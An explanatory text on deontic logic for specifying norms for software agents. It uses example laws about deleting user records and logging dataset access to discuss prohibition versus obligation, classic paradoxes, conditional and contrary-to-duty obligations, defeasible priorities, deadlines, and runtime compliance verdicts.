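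Anyone who thinks prohibitions differ from obligations has to reject one of the first three steps. If laws govern acts rather than propositions, the first step is doubtful, and so is the second, because it isn't obvious what the negation of an act is. The third leaves out how serious a duty is, and many ethicists think duties not to harm are more serious than duties to help.

### One instance or every instance

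Laws are usually about types of event, and here the two operators seem to behave differently. One log entry is enough to satisfy "required: log", but "forbidden: delete" rules out every deletion. The difference comes from the shorthand. Let e stand for any event that happens in the period the law covers, and write ∃e for "at least one event e" and ∀e for "every event e". Once the agent has read the dataset, the two laws are:

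> Law A: F∃e Delete(e)
>
> Law B: O∃e Log(e)

Both operators apply to a claim that at least one event of some type happens. By SDL's definition, Law A is the same as O¬∃e Delete(e). Negating "at least one event is a deletion" gives "every event is something other than a deletion", so Law A is also the same as O∀e ¬Delete(e). The equivalence therefore still holds.

Omitting the quantifiers makes it easy to misplace the negation. Someone who writes Law A as "O(not delete)" and reads it like "O(log)" may think it requires at least one event that is not a deletion, or O∃e ¬Delete(e). An agent could satisfy that law by sending one email and then deleting every user record. Alberti and colleagues avoid this mistake by stipulating that a variable means "some" if it occurs only in expected events and "every" if it occurs only in events expected not to happen.

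Prohibiting a type of event also prohibits every particular event of that type, but requiring a type of event does not make any particular one obligatory. If no acceptable world contains a deletion, each possible deletion is forbidden. Law B makes no particular log entry obligatory, because the agent could write the entry after 10 seconds in one acceptable world and after 40 seconds in another.

The law "no agent may leave an access unlogged" forbids the absence of a log entry. It becomes F¬∃e Log(e), which is equivalent to O∃e Log(e), so it is Law B in different words. An unlogged access doesn't have to be an event, since the operators apply to propositions and the absence of an event is a proposition.

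### Acts and their complements

Meyer thought that much of the early literature, including von Wright's and Anderson's work, was confused about whether its operators applied to propositions or to acts. His own logic applies them to acts. It builds on dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about what programs do, and it adapts Anderson's idea of a special sentence for violations, written here as V. The formula [α]V means that V is true after every way of performing the act α. The definitions are:

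> Fα means [α]V
>
> Oα means F(not-α), which is [not-α]V

Here not-α is the complement of α, meaning whatever counts as not performing it. Law A becomes [delete]V. Once an agent has read the dataset, Law B becomes [not-log]V, leaving aside the 60 seconds. Prohibition is now the simpler notion because obligation needs a complement, and Meyer and colleagues concede that there is no obvious unique way to define one.

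Suppose first that not-α means doing nothing. Then O(log), O(answer an email) and every other obligation mean that doing nothing leads to a violation, so if one act were obligatory, all of them would be. Giving each law its own violation constant would remove that problem, but an agent that answered emails instead of logging would still not violate the duty to log, because it would be doing something. The equivalence between forbidding an act and requiring its absence would also fail. A ban on deleting would have to be equivalent to a duty to do nothing, and an agent that only read a public document would break that duty without breaking the ban.

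Suppose instead that not-α means doing anything other than α. One way to make this exact is to treat an act as the set of state changes it can produce, where each change is a pair of a starting state and a resulting state. The complement is then every other pair of states. This is too broad, since it includes changes that no available act could produce, and O(log) would require all of them to end in violation. Broersen (2004), in *Action negation and alternative reductions for dynamic deontic logics*, limits the complement roughly to changes that the agent could produce by combining elementary acts from a chosen list. What counts as not logging then depends on that list, so if a designer includes only logging, reading and deleting, waiting does not count as not logging.

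In 1988, Meyer had compared acts by name rather than by effect. In his system, an agent proceeds in steps, each a non-empty set of elementary acts performed together. Logging covers every course of action whose next step includes the log act, even if the agent also answers an email in that step. The complement covers those whose next step does not include it. Since steps can't be empty, a designer who wants to describe an idle agent has to add waiting as an act.

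Meyer wants two acts with the same effect to count as different acts, and acknowledges that this may be controversial. It can also create a problem for Law B. Suppose running the log command and typing the entry by hand lead to the same state. Under O(log), typing the entry is a way of not logging, so V must be true in the resulting state. But the log command leads to that state too, so an agent that does its duty ends up in violation. To avoid this, the designer has to make the two states differ, for example by recording which method the agent used. If acts are sets of state changes, the problem doesn't arise, because typing the entry counts as logging.

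Meyer also made this choice because of how it handles sequences. If an agent must check a request and then delete a record, it can fail either by not checking or by checking and then not deleting. His complement of a sequence covers exactly these two cases. As a result, an obligation to do α and then β is equivalent to an obligation to do α together with an obligation, after α, to do β.

Wyner (2006), in *A Functional Program for Agents, Actions, and Deontic Specifications*, objects to treating every other act as the complement of a given act. If Bill must deliver pizzas for an hour, most of what he does neither fulfils nor violates the obligation. Wyner instead gives each act a specific opposite. For example, remaining in a room is the opposite of leaving it. In his program, an act and its opposite have the same starting conditions and the same results, except for one result that is reversed.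 Only the opposite of an obligatory act violates the obligation, and acts outside the pair are neutral.

This fits "leave the room" well but fits Law B badly, because under it an agent could read the dataset, then perform one neutral act after another for a year without violating the law. The objection to Meyer's complement still holds, though. If not logging means doing anything else in the next step, an agent that answers one email before logging has already broken the law, although it has most of a minute left. The missing element is a deadline, which makes Law B's complement a whole minute that contains no log entry, whatever else the agent does.

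Some logicians use refraining as the complement. *A temporal dynamic deontic logic* (2018) takes refraining from an act to be doing something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* describes a more demanding analysis as widely endorsed, on which an agent refrains from bringing something about only if it brings it about that it does not do so. On this analysis, a sleeping clerk deletes no records but does not refrain from deleting them. The clerk still obeys Law A, so a duty to refrain would be stricter than that law.

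Meyer's definition of prohibition has problems even when no complement is involved. It forbids α when [α]V holds, meaning that every way of performing α ends in violation, so a single harmless way of deleting a record would make deletion permitted. The alternative definition forbids an act if at least one way of performing it ends in violation, so it would forbid driving because one can drive drunk. According to the abstract of *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, both definitions lead to implausible theorems.

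The definition also considers only the state in which an act ends, and Meyer describes two repairs. Once V is true, any act that leaves it true counts as forbidden, however innocent it is. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa therefore separated acts that take an agent from a good state into a violation from acts that leave an existing violation in place. In 1996, Van der Meyden pointed out the opposite problem, that if opening a door is permitted after killing the president, the logic permits killing the president and then opening the door. He instead marked individual steps as permitted, along with whole sequences made up of permitted steps.

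These points don't refute the equivalence between prohibition and obligation. Meyer's system keeps it, because he stipulates that the complement of a complement is the original act. But the equivalence is only as clear as the definition of the complement, and the designer has to choose that definition for acts, though not for propositions.

### Complying by doing nothing

An agent that does nothing deletes nothing, so it complies with Law A. More generally, for laws about an agent's own acts, doing nothing satisfies prohibitions but generally not obligations. A prohibition requires that none of the agent's acts be of a certain type, which is true if the agent performs no acts, whereas an obligation requires at least one act. Law B is a partial exception because the duty to log is conditional on reading the dataset. An agent that is idle from the start never reads the dataset and so never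 has to log, but an agent that goes idle just after reading breaks the law a minute later.

The claim about prohibitions holds only if the law does not forbid inaction itself. Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* discusses two trains that run in opposite directions round a circular track. They have separate tracks except in one narrow tunnel, where they crash if both are inside. Each train can move forward or stay where it is, and one rule forbids waiting in the tunnel, so a train that does nothing there breaks the rule. Conversely, some obligations require only inaction. In Wyner's example of an obligation to remain in a room, Jill can comply by sitting still.

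For laws about outcomes, the claim fails altogether. Consider the law "no user record may be lost". If a disk fails and the only agent in charge does nothing, records are lost and the law is broken. The equivalent law "every user record must be preserved" is broken too. Meyer and colleagues call such a law an "ought-to-be", which describes what the states of a system should be like, and contrast it with an "ought-to-do", which concerns behaviour. They recommend a different logic for each. Meyer later reported that he, d'Altan and Wieringa had argued that ought-to-be laws can't be reduced to ought-to-do laws.

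Lawmakers often want to prevent an outcome but forbid an act instead. Bench-Capon notices this in both the Ten Commandments and multi-agent systems. He argues that it happens because agents often can't tell what their acts will lead to, since the result depends on what others do at the same moment. Entering the tunnel is usually harmless, but a train can't be sure of this when the other train might enter too, so the safe rule is not to enter unless the other train is away. Each agent can also obey such a rule by its own efforts, which isn't true of a ban on crashes.

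### Negative and positive duties

Ethicists distinguish negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties, such as the duty to help them. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, argued that negative duties are generally stricter. She compared two people who can each save five lives by causing one death. The driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five workers and towards one. A judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages by having an innocent man executed. The driver will kill someone either way, so Foot thought he should kill as few people as possible. The judge would have to break a negative duty in order to fulfil a positive one, and she thought he must not. She added that even a parent's strict duty to feed a child does not permit the parent to murder someone to get food.

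Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. If the bystander does nothing, five people die but the bystander kills nobody. On Foot's account, the bystander must therefore leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the bystander could permissibly throw it, so the greater strictness of negative duties could not be the whole explanation. She changed her mind about this case in *Turning the Trolley* (2008). James Rachels attacked the related distinction between killing and letting die in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). He described one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning by accident and watches without helping. Rachels saw no moral difference between them.

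Even if Foot is right, the third step of the argument for equivalence still holds. She compares duties with different contents, such as not killing one person and saving five, while the equivalence concerns two ways of stating one duty. "Ensure that you do not kill" is as strict as "do not kill". SDL has no way to rank duties. A designer who wants Law A to take priority over Law B has to state that separately, because rewriting Law A with an O would not make it weaker.

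### Laws that are hard to classify

The rule "read only after approval" prohibits any reading without earlier approval. It does not require the agent to obtain approval, so an agent that never asks and never reads complies. The equivalent obligation is that every reading should have an earlier approval, which is true if there are no readings. In Meyer's logic, one can write F(read) for the time before approval and add that the approval makes reading permitted. O(approve; read), where the semicolon means "and then", would be wrong because it would require someone to approve a reading and the agent to carry it out, even if nobody needed the data.

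"Keep the door closed" describes a state, so whether it is a prohibition or an obligation depends on the circumstances. If the door is already closed and only the agent can open it, the law amounts to F(open the door), and the agent can comply by doing nothing. If the door is open when the law comes into force, the agent has to close it. If the wind or other people can open it, the agent also has to close it each time they do, and the law needs a time limit, because no agent can close a door the instant it opens. F(open the door) alone would let the agent leave an open door open.

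When the operators apply to propositions, "it is obligatory that the door is closed" and "it is forbidden that the door is open" express the same law. The prohibition on opening the door and the obligation to close it appear only when a designer translates the required state into acts for a particular agent.

### One aim, two operators

Two laws can also serve the same aim without being equivalent. Bench-Capon takes this idea from a 1995 paper by Winkels and den Haan on automated legislative drafting, which describes four ways drafters can vary the norms for one objective. They can change the operator, whether conduct is acceptable by default, whether the norm is written from the viewpoint of the legislator or of the people it governs, and how abstract the description is.

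The trains show what the choice involves. Each train can be away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it, which gives nine combined states. The aim is to avoid the state in which both are inside. Bench-Capon describes one solution that uses prohibitions and offers another that uses obligations:

- **Prohibitions.** Neither train may wait in the tunnel. The eastbound train may not enter the tunnel unless it is waiting and the westbound train is away.
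- **Obligations.** A train must move. As an exception, the eastbound train must stay where it is when it is waiting to enter, unless the westbound train is away.

Both sets of laws prevent crashes if the trains obey them, but they allow different histories. Suppose both trains are waiting to enter. Under the prohibitions, the eastbound train must stay where it is and the westbound train may enter but doesn't have to, so both could wait forever without breaking a rule. Under the obligations, the westbound train has to move and the eastbound train eventually gets its turn, so these laws ensure progress as well as safety.

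Prohibitions are usually simpler to put into a model in which every act is available by default, because a prohibition removes one act while an obligation removes every act except the required one. When only two acts are available, as in the train example, forbidding one in a given state is the same as requiring the other. But Bench-Capon finds his obligations, with their nested exceptions, much more concise than listing the forbidden moves state by state. He also warns that agents must be able to tell whether they are complying. On a long circuit, the eastbound train might be unable to see whether the westbound train is away, and then neither the prohibition nor the obligation gives it clear guidance.

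A prohibition could also serve the aim of Law B, which is to record every access to regulated data: "no agent may read a regulated dataset before logging the access". The two laws differ when the logging service is down. Under Law B, an agent may start reading but breaks the law if the service does not recover within 60 seconds. Under the prohibition, the agent can comply by not reading at all, though it may then be unable to do its work. Even when the service is running, the prohibition can lead to false entries, because an agent may log an access and then fail to open the dataset.

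## Where the standard logic misreads written laws

Standard deontic logic (SDL) handles Laws A and B with little trouble when each is taken alone. Problems arise from what SDL infers from laws, especially when a rulebook also contains exceptions, duties to repair damage, and instructions that apply when someone does a forbidden act. Philosophers call the best-known cases paradoxes, although each is a valid derivation from laws that seem harmless.

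### Obligations that nobody enacted

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the earliest of these puzzles in 1941. In his example, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Law B has the same problem. As before, l is "the agent logs the access" and d is "an agent deletes a user record".

1. Ol holds, because the agent has read the dataset and Law B applies.
2. l → (l ∨ d) is a theorem, because "l or d" is true whenever l is.
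3. By RM, the rule that whatever follows from an obligatory sentence is also obligatory, Ol → O(l ∨ d).
4. Therefore O(l ∨ d): the agent ought to log the access or delete a record.

An agent that logs nothing and deletes a record makes l ∨ d true, so it has apparently fulfilled an obligation by deleting the record. A compliance report that counted fulfilled obligations would include this one.

Some logicians see no problem here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Føllesdal and Hilpinen attribute the puzzle to an elementary confusion. Castañeda attributed it to conversational habits, since nobody who knows that John must post the letter would tell him only to post it or burn it. They have a point about the logic, because O(l ∨ d) does not permit the deletion, and an agent that deletes a record without logging still violates both Law A and Law B. But a program that reports on compliance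 needs a specification of which obligations to check, and SDL supplies infinitely many.

Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, blame such problems on the focus on logical consequence. They treat laws as goals, and the task is to find a course of action, preferably the best one, that makes the goals true. They also define a form of consequence in which a sentence is obligatory if it is true in every best way of meeting the goals. O(l ∨ d) still follows from Law B under this definition, but this makes no difference because "log or delete" is not one of the goals, so nobody has to check it. Labelled violation constants have the same effect, since only enacted laws get labels.

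The other reply is to drop RM. One way is neighbourhood semantics, which replaces the acceptable worlds with a list of sets of worlds. Op is true if the set of worlds where p is true is on the list. Law B adds the set of worlds where the agent logs the access. The larger set, where the agent logs or deletes, is not on the list unless another law adds it, so step 3 fails. Logically equivalent sentences remain interchangeable, but dropping RM also blocks useful inferences. If a law requires an agent to log the access and notify a supervisor, it no longer follows that the agent must log the access.

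For checking compliance, the first reply is enough and costs less. It does not help when the enacted laws themselves produce a contradiction.

### Laws about how to do a forbidden act

Unlike obligations, which extend to weaker statements, prohibitions extend to stronger ones. If p is forbidden, so is p ∧ q for any q, because ¬p implies ¬(p ∧ q) and so, by RM, O¬p implies O¬(p ∧ q). Law A therefore forbids both deleting a record on a Thursday and deleting a record while keeping a copy.

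In the standard logic, a law also applies to whatever follows logically from it, which is usually what a legislator wants. Lou Goble gave the example of a law against camping on public streets at any time. Someone caught camping on Thursday night would have a poor defence in saying that the law never mentioned Thursday night. John Broome replied that the camper has broken the law against camping at any time, so we don't need to derive a separate law about Thursdays. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins support Broome by adding a second law that permits camping on Tuesdays. If the ban strictly implies a ban for each day, the two laws contradict each other. Governatori and Mullins suggest that legal systems instead extend a law to its consequences by default, and that a more specific law, such as the Tuesday permission, can block the extension.

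The spread of prohibitions causes serious problems when a law also regulates how to do a forbidden act. James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murder (1984) has three sentences: Smith ought not to kill his mother; if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently; and he kills her. A company could easily write something similar by adding to Law A that an agent that deletes a user record must delete it and keep a copy. Let c be "the agent keeps a copy".

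1. O¬d, by Law A.
2. d → O(d ∧ c), by the new law.
3. d, because an agent deletes a record.
4. O(d ∧ c), from 2 and 3.
5. Od, from 4 by RM, because d ∧ c implies d.

Steps 1 and 5 together violate SDL's no-conflict axiom. The company wanted to limit the harm from deletions, but SDL yields a duty to delete.

One reply is that the new law has been mistranslated. Only what the agent is supposed to add belongs after the O, so the law should be d → Oc. Oc does not imply that the agent must delete anything. McNamara and Prakken trace this diagnosis to Castañeda's work. It fits the company's law because keeping a copy is a separate act from deleting, but it fits Forrester's example less well because the gentleness cannot exist without the killing.

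Dropping RM blocks step 5, but it also hides a conflict that a lawyer would notice. Governatori and Mullins imagine a forest where one law forbids campers to light any fire and another requires rangers to light their fires with a gas burner. A ranger who camps there has both duties. Lighting a gas burner is lighting a fire, but without RM the two duties don't conflict in the logic. Governatori and Mullins's default rule exposes the conflict by extending the fire ban to gas burners. The ranking of the two laws then decides which one prevails, and if the ban ranks higher, the ranger may not light a fire.

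Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan puzzle (1958) shows the same drafting error in a law about helping. Suppose a designer translates "an agent must restore a record that someone has deleted" as "it is obligatory that someone has deleted the record and the agent restores it". By RM, it is then obligatory that someone has deleted the record. The deletion should instead be a condition in front of the operator, because it is a circumstance in which the duty applies, although conditions raise a puzzle of their own.

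### Duties that follow a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once someone has violated another law. "If an agent deletes a record, it must restore it" is an example, because Law A forbids deleting records. Law B's duty to log also depends on a condition, but it is not contrary-to-duty, because reading the dataset violates no law.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that SDL has no satisfactory way to write such duties. He used four sentences:

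1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

A company that keeps backups might have four sentences of the same form. Let r be "the agent runs a restore", and suppose a needless restore would overwrite current data with old data.

1. An agent ought not to delete a user record.
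2. It ought to be that if an agent deletes nothing, it does not run a restore.
3. If an agent deletes a record, it ought to run a restore.
4. An agent deletes a record.

These sentences are consistent, since all four could be true of an ordinary company. They are also independent, meaning none follows from the others. A good translation should preserve both properties. Sentences 1 and 4 become O¬d and d. For each of the two conditionals, SDL allows the O to go in front of either the whole conditional or its second half, so there are four combinations.

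| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬r) | d → Or | The four sentences are inconsistent |
| O(¬d → ¬r) | O(d → r) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| ¬d → O¬r | d → Or | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| ¬d → O¬r | O(d → r) | Sentence 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 |

The first row is the most literal translation. Sentences 1 and 2 give O¬r by the K axiom, and sentences 3 and 4 give Or by modus ponens, so the agent both ought to run a restore and ought not to.

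In the second row, the repair duty becomes redundant. Because → is material implication, ¬d implies d → r, so by RM, Law A implies O(d → r). Law A implies O(d → ¬r) in the same way. The company would therefore already have a law requiring an agent to restore what it deletes and another requiring it not to, without having written either.

The third row has a similar fault. Once an agent has deleted a record, ¬d is false, so ¬d → O¬r is true regardless of the company's policy on restores.

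A company without sentence 2 can consistently write its repair duty as d → Or. After a deletion, SDL combines this duty with Law A into O(¬d ∧ r), which requires the agent to restore the record and never to have deleted it. Similarly, in Chisholm's story, Jones ought to help his neighbours and also tell them he is not coming. McNamara and Prakken report that Prakken and Sergot named this the pragmatic oddity. It would not affect a program that checks each law separately, but it would be a problem for one that plans by aiming for an acceptable world, because no acceptable world can be reached after the deletion.

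### Conditional obligation

Most logicians concluded that an obligation with a condition needs an operator, or at least a conditional, that SDL lacks. The usual notation is O(q | p), read as "q is obligatory given p". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 semantics, worlds are ranked from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. An ordinary obligation Oq is then O(q | ⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true, so q must hold in all the best worlds overall.

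The company's policy corresponds to this ranking, from best to worst:

1. no deletion and no restore
2. a deletion and a restore
3. no deletion but a restore
4. a deletion and no restore

The best world overall contains no deletion, so O¬d is true. The best world without a deletion contains no restore, so O(¬r | ¬d) is true. The best world with a deletion contains a restore, so O(r | d) is true. All three laws are therefore true together, and remain so even if an agent deletes a record. The repair duty is independent of Law A, because swapping the second and fourth worlds makes O(r | d) false but leaves O¬d true. SDL cannot draw this distinction, because it classes both worlds with a deletion as unacceptable.

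Conditional obligations also allow exceptions. O(q | p) does not imply O(q | p ∧ s), because the best worlds where p holds may not include any where s also holds. In McNamara and Prakken's example, a person should pass the salt shaker if someone asks for it, but not if someone asks and the shaker contains poison.

An agent still has to find out what it must do now, which means getting from O(q | p) to Oq. There are two ways to do this:

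- **Factual detachment.** From p and O(q | p), infer Oq.
- **Deontic detachment.** From Op and O(q | p), infer Oq.

Factual detachment and deontic detachment both look reasonable, but together they bring back Chisholm's contradiction. If an agent has deleted a record (d), factual detachment with O(r | d) gives Or. But the agent ought not to have deleted it, so deontic detachment with O(¬r | ¬d) gives O¬r. Any logic that rules out conflicting obligations has to restrict at least one of the two principles.

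If we keep only factual detachment, the agent acquires a duty to restore the record, as the company wants. But an agent that is going to do something forbidden then also acquires new duties because of it, even while it could still avoid the act. In Forrester's case, Smith would acquire a duty to kill his mother gently because he is going to kill her, even though he can and should refrain from killing her at all. Keeping only deontic detachment avoids this, but then the agent never acquires an actual duty to restore the record. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks what such conditional laws are for if nobody can ever apply them to the facts.

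A common compromise allows factual detachment only once the condition is settled, meaning that nothing can change it any more. Before any deletion, the agent has a duty not to run a restore. Once it has deleted a record, the deletion can no longer be avoided, so a duty to restore replaces the first one. This works well for repair duties, because a repair comes after the damage. It fails for the gentle murder, where the killing and its gentleness happen together. It also fails for Chisholm's original story, because Jones may decide to stay at home while he still has time to go. The logicians Carmo and Jones therefore extended "settled" to cover what an agent has decided. Donald Nute instead treated deontic detachment as a default that lapses when there is evidence of a violation.

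Other notations include the fallback in the law itself. Governatori and Mullins use an operator from earlier work by Governatori and Rotolo, in which Law A with its repair duty becomes O¬d ⊗ Or. The agent must not delete the record. If it does, it must restore the record, which compensates for the violation. Kowalski and Satoh turn the law into a hard constraint with a choice, "either no agent deletes the record or the agent restores it", and state separately that the first option is better. If the agent deletes the record and does not restore it, the constraint is false and the specification contradicts the history, so the designer has to add further options. In one of their examples, an agent should eliminate a threat within three units of time, escape within five if it fails to do so, and submit if it also fails to escape.

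### Conflicts and priority rules

A rulebook that both requires and forbids one event has no model in SDL, as in the earlier example of a deletion ban and a duty to delete on request. Logics that allow conflicts, such as Goble's P, lose some inferences. For example, if an agent ought to log the access, and it ought to be that any log entry the agent writes names the agent, one cannot infer in P that the agent ought to write an entry that names the agent.

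Many conflicts are just between a general rule and its exception. Kowalski and Satoh give the example of two rules of table manners, "don't eat with your fingers" and a second rule that one should eat cold asparagus with one's fingers. When cold asparagus is served, SDL derives both a duty to use one's fingers and a duty not to. Anyone who knows the rules takes the second to override the first.

Defeasible deontic logics are designed for such cases. A conclusion in these logics is defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it. Each law is a rule with conditions and a conclusion, and some rules rank above others. As Governatori and Mullins describe the general method, deriving a conclusion takes two steps:

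1. Find a rule for the conclusion whose conditions are met.
2. Check every rule for an incompatible conclusion. Each must either have an unmet condition or be weaker than some applicable rule for the conclusion.

Joshi and colleagues give an example about exporting data. An organisation prohibits all agents from exporting regulated datasets. Another rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from an issuer named in the policy, and a priority rule ranks this permission above the prohibition. Both rules apply to an agent with such a credential, but the permission takes priority, so the agent may export the dataset. The prohibition still applies to agents with no credential or a credential from another issuer. In SDL, the two rules would contradict each other for the agent with the right credential, because "permitted" there means "not forbidden".

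Joshi and colleagues claim that simpler policy engines cannot express this policy. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, and the engine that runs Rego settles conflicts by the order in which it loads policies. A Cedar author could probably get the same verdicts, though, by narrowing the prohibition to agents without the credential. The priority rule still lets the organisation add another exception, such as export under a subpoena, without rewriting the ban, and lets an auditor look up which law prevailed and why. But somebody has to notice a conflict before writing a priority for it, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a tool for finding conflicts in advance.

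If one law forbids an event, another requires it, and neither outranks the other, neither the prohibition nor the obligation can be derived. Governatori and Mullins argue that the event and its absence should then both count as permitted, because other laws may depend on whether the event is permitted and a judge cannot refuse to decide. Under this approach, if a company forbids deletions but requires them on request, and ranks neither law above the other, its agents are free to carry out a requested deletion or not. Labelled violation constants would record a violation in both cases.

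A priority is also the wrong remedy for some conflicts. In a case that Governatori and Mullins take from English law, *J Lauritzen v Wijsmuller* (1990), a company planned to perform two contracts with two ships. One ship sank, and the company could not perform both contracts with the remaining ship. The court awarded damages for breach of the contract it abandoned. Neither contract was an exception to the other, so both duties remained in force. In contrast, an agent that exports a dataset with the right credential has violated nothing. Before ranking two laws, a designer has to decide whether the weaker one lapses or is violated.

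### Evidence from a university's policies

Little is known about how often these problems arise in real rulebooks. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) studied the related question of whether first-order logic with the three deontic operators is expressive enough for a real institution's policies. First-order logic can generalise over things such as students, fees and dates. Higher-order logic can also generalise over properties and sets of those things, but is much harder to compute with.

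The policies came from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. Kaewsawee and colleagues used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to identify 443 rules in 1,663 sentences from five documents and translate each rule into a formula. They then checked whether any of the rules needed higher-order logic. A program searched all the rules and formulas for six signs of it, such as generalising over predicates or over policies. Kaewsawee then read the 92 rules for which the model had produced no usable formula, since a higher-order rule could have caused the failure. Neither check found a higher-order rule. Most of the 92 were long or compound sentences, including one that permits students to join a waiting list and also requires staff to serve them in queue order.

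Kaewsawee and colleagues found no rule among 443 that needs higher-order logic, and they calculate with 95% confidence that at most 0.67% of rules do. This figure assumes that the audit missed nothing, but only the program checked 351 of the rules, and one author read the rest. The paper presents the result as a finding about one university's policies, not a proof.

A designer can learn little from the audit about Ross's, Forrester's or Chisholm's puzzles. All three use plain sentences with no generalisation, so a rulebook full of repair duties would also have scored zero. A logic can express a law and still yield the wrong conclusions from it. Kaewsawee and colleagues recognise that SDL handles exceptions awkwardly, and their system records them separately, as links marking one rule as overriding another. It produced 12 such links, which suggests that explicit exceptions were uncommon in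 these policies, but the count was automated and does not cover repair duties or unresolved conflicts.

The model more often mistook one operator for another, labelling 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. Human annotators had also mislabelled 12 rules containing "may" as permissions, when ten were obligations and two, worded "may not", were prohibitions. On a separate set of 200 lease clauses, the model recognised almost none of the permissions. Leases often grant permissions with "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as marking an obligation.

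## When each kind of law counts as broken

Law B gives an agent 60 seconds, a time limit that standard deontic logic (SDL) can't express. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, who note that most deontic formalisms have no temporal operators, distinguish the time when a duty is in force from the time it applies to. For example, a patient can have a duty today to show up at the dentist's tomorrow. Staying at home today doesn't violate that duty, so a definition of violation has to use the time the duty applies to.

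### Laws over an interval

Let [s, t) be the interval that starts at time s and runs up to, but does not include, time t. For a type of event E, write F[s,t)E for the law that forbids E during the interval and O[s,t)E for the law that requires it. A history complies with each law under these conditions:

- **F[s,t)E:** no event of type E happens at any time u with s ≤ u < t.
- **O[s,t)E:** at least one event of type E happens at some time u with s ≤ u < t.

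Under Law B, an agent that reads the regulated dataset at 09:10:00 has the duty O[09:10:00, 09:11:00)Log. A ban on deletions during a morning audit is F[09:00, 12:00)Delete. Neither kind of law is violated or fulfilled until one of the following two things happens.

| What happens | Prohibition F[s,t)E | Obligation O[s,t)E |
|---|---|---|
| The first event of type E in the interval | violated | fulfilled |
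| Time t arrives without such an event | fulfilled | violated |

An agent violates a prohibition if it does what is forbidden at any moment in the interval, so it can fulfil the prohibition only by refraining until the interval ends at t. An obligation can be fulfilled early, and the agent violates it only if it still hasn't done what is required by t.

A later deadline therefore makes a prohibition stricter, as when the audit ban is extended to 18:00, but makes a duty to do something once more lenient, as when Law B gives agents 90 seconds to log. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, overlook this difference. They classify a change to either a prohibition or an obligation as a relaxation if it lets the norm end in more situations. That is right for a ban, and for their example of keeping a car's speed below 50 km/h until it leaves the road. It is wrong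 for a duty to do something once, because an earlier end leaves less time to comply.

The half-open interval comes from *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017). Under this convention, a log entry at exactly 09:11:00 is too late and a deletion at exactly noon is allowed. A designer who wants "within 60 seconds" to include the sixtieth second has to set t slightly later.

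For actions that take time, Shams and colleagues define two versions of each law. One covers starting the action within the interval, and the other covers both starting and finishing it there. In their example, an agent planning the response to an earthquake must not build a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks. Building one takes four units, so no agent could violate the ban if it covered only shelters both started and finished in the interval. They use the version about starting. The agent also has a duty to block the main road within five units, and there they require it to both start and finish, since a half-blocked road serves no purpose.

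The deadline can also be an event whose time nobody knows in advance. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, give the example "I must finish work before dinner". Their general rule derives a violation when the deadline arrives and the duty is still in force, so there is no violation if nobody ever serves dinner. Under *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020), by contrast, a completed process violates such a duty if it never did what was required while the duty was in force. The end of the process would then serve as a deadline even if dinner never comes.

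### Laws with no end point

Law A has no end point. If an agent deletes a user record at 09:05:00, the violation is certain from that moment. If it deletes nothing all day, it has complied so far, but it could still delete a record tomorrow. An observer can therefore detect a violation of an open-ended prohibition but can never confirm that the agent has fulfilled it.

By contrast, an open-ended obligation can be fulfilled at a particular time, but delay alone never violates it. Suppose Law B had no time limit and only required an agent that read the dataset to log the access at some point. A log entry would fulfil the obligation, but an agent that had written nothing for ten years would not yet have violated it, because it might write the entry tomorrow.

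Computer scientists describe this contrast with two terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. Roughly, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave liveness a formal definition in 1985. In terms of histories, the definitions are:

- **Safety:** every history that breaks the law does so by some finite point, after which no continuation can comply.
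- **Liveness:** every finite history has at least one continuation that complies.

Law A is a safety property because once a deletion has happened, no later event can undo the violation. "The agent eventually logs the access" is a liveness property because, however long the agent has waited, it can still log the access.

An obligation with a fixed deadline, such as Law B, is a safety property, so the distinction between prohibitions and obligations does not match the one between safety and liveness properties. Any history that breaks Law B contains a reading followed by 60 seconds without the required entry, and nothing that happens afterwards can put an entry into that minute. This assumes that the history includes the passage of time. In a list of events without a clock, a minute without events looks the same as a second without events.

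Some prohibitions are not safety properties. For example, no finite history breaks the law "No agent may go on retrying a failed request forever", because the agent could still stop after any number of retries.

### Verdicts before the history is over

A monitor has to report on a law while the history is still going on. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed three verdicts for this purpose, which depend on all the ways in which the history so far could continue:

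- **Violated:** every continuation breaks the law.
- **Fulfilled:** every continuation complies with it.
- **Undecided:** some continuations break the law and others comply.

Fulfilled and violated are final verdicts. At 09:10:30, the duty from the 09:10:00 reading is undecided if the agent has not yet logged the access. The verdict becomes fulfilled if the agent logs it at 09:10:40, or violated if the agent still has not logged it by 09:11:00.

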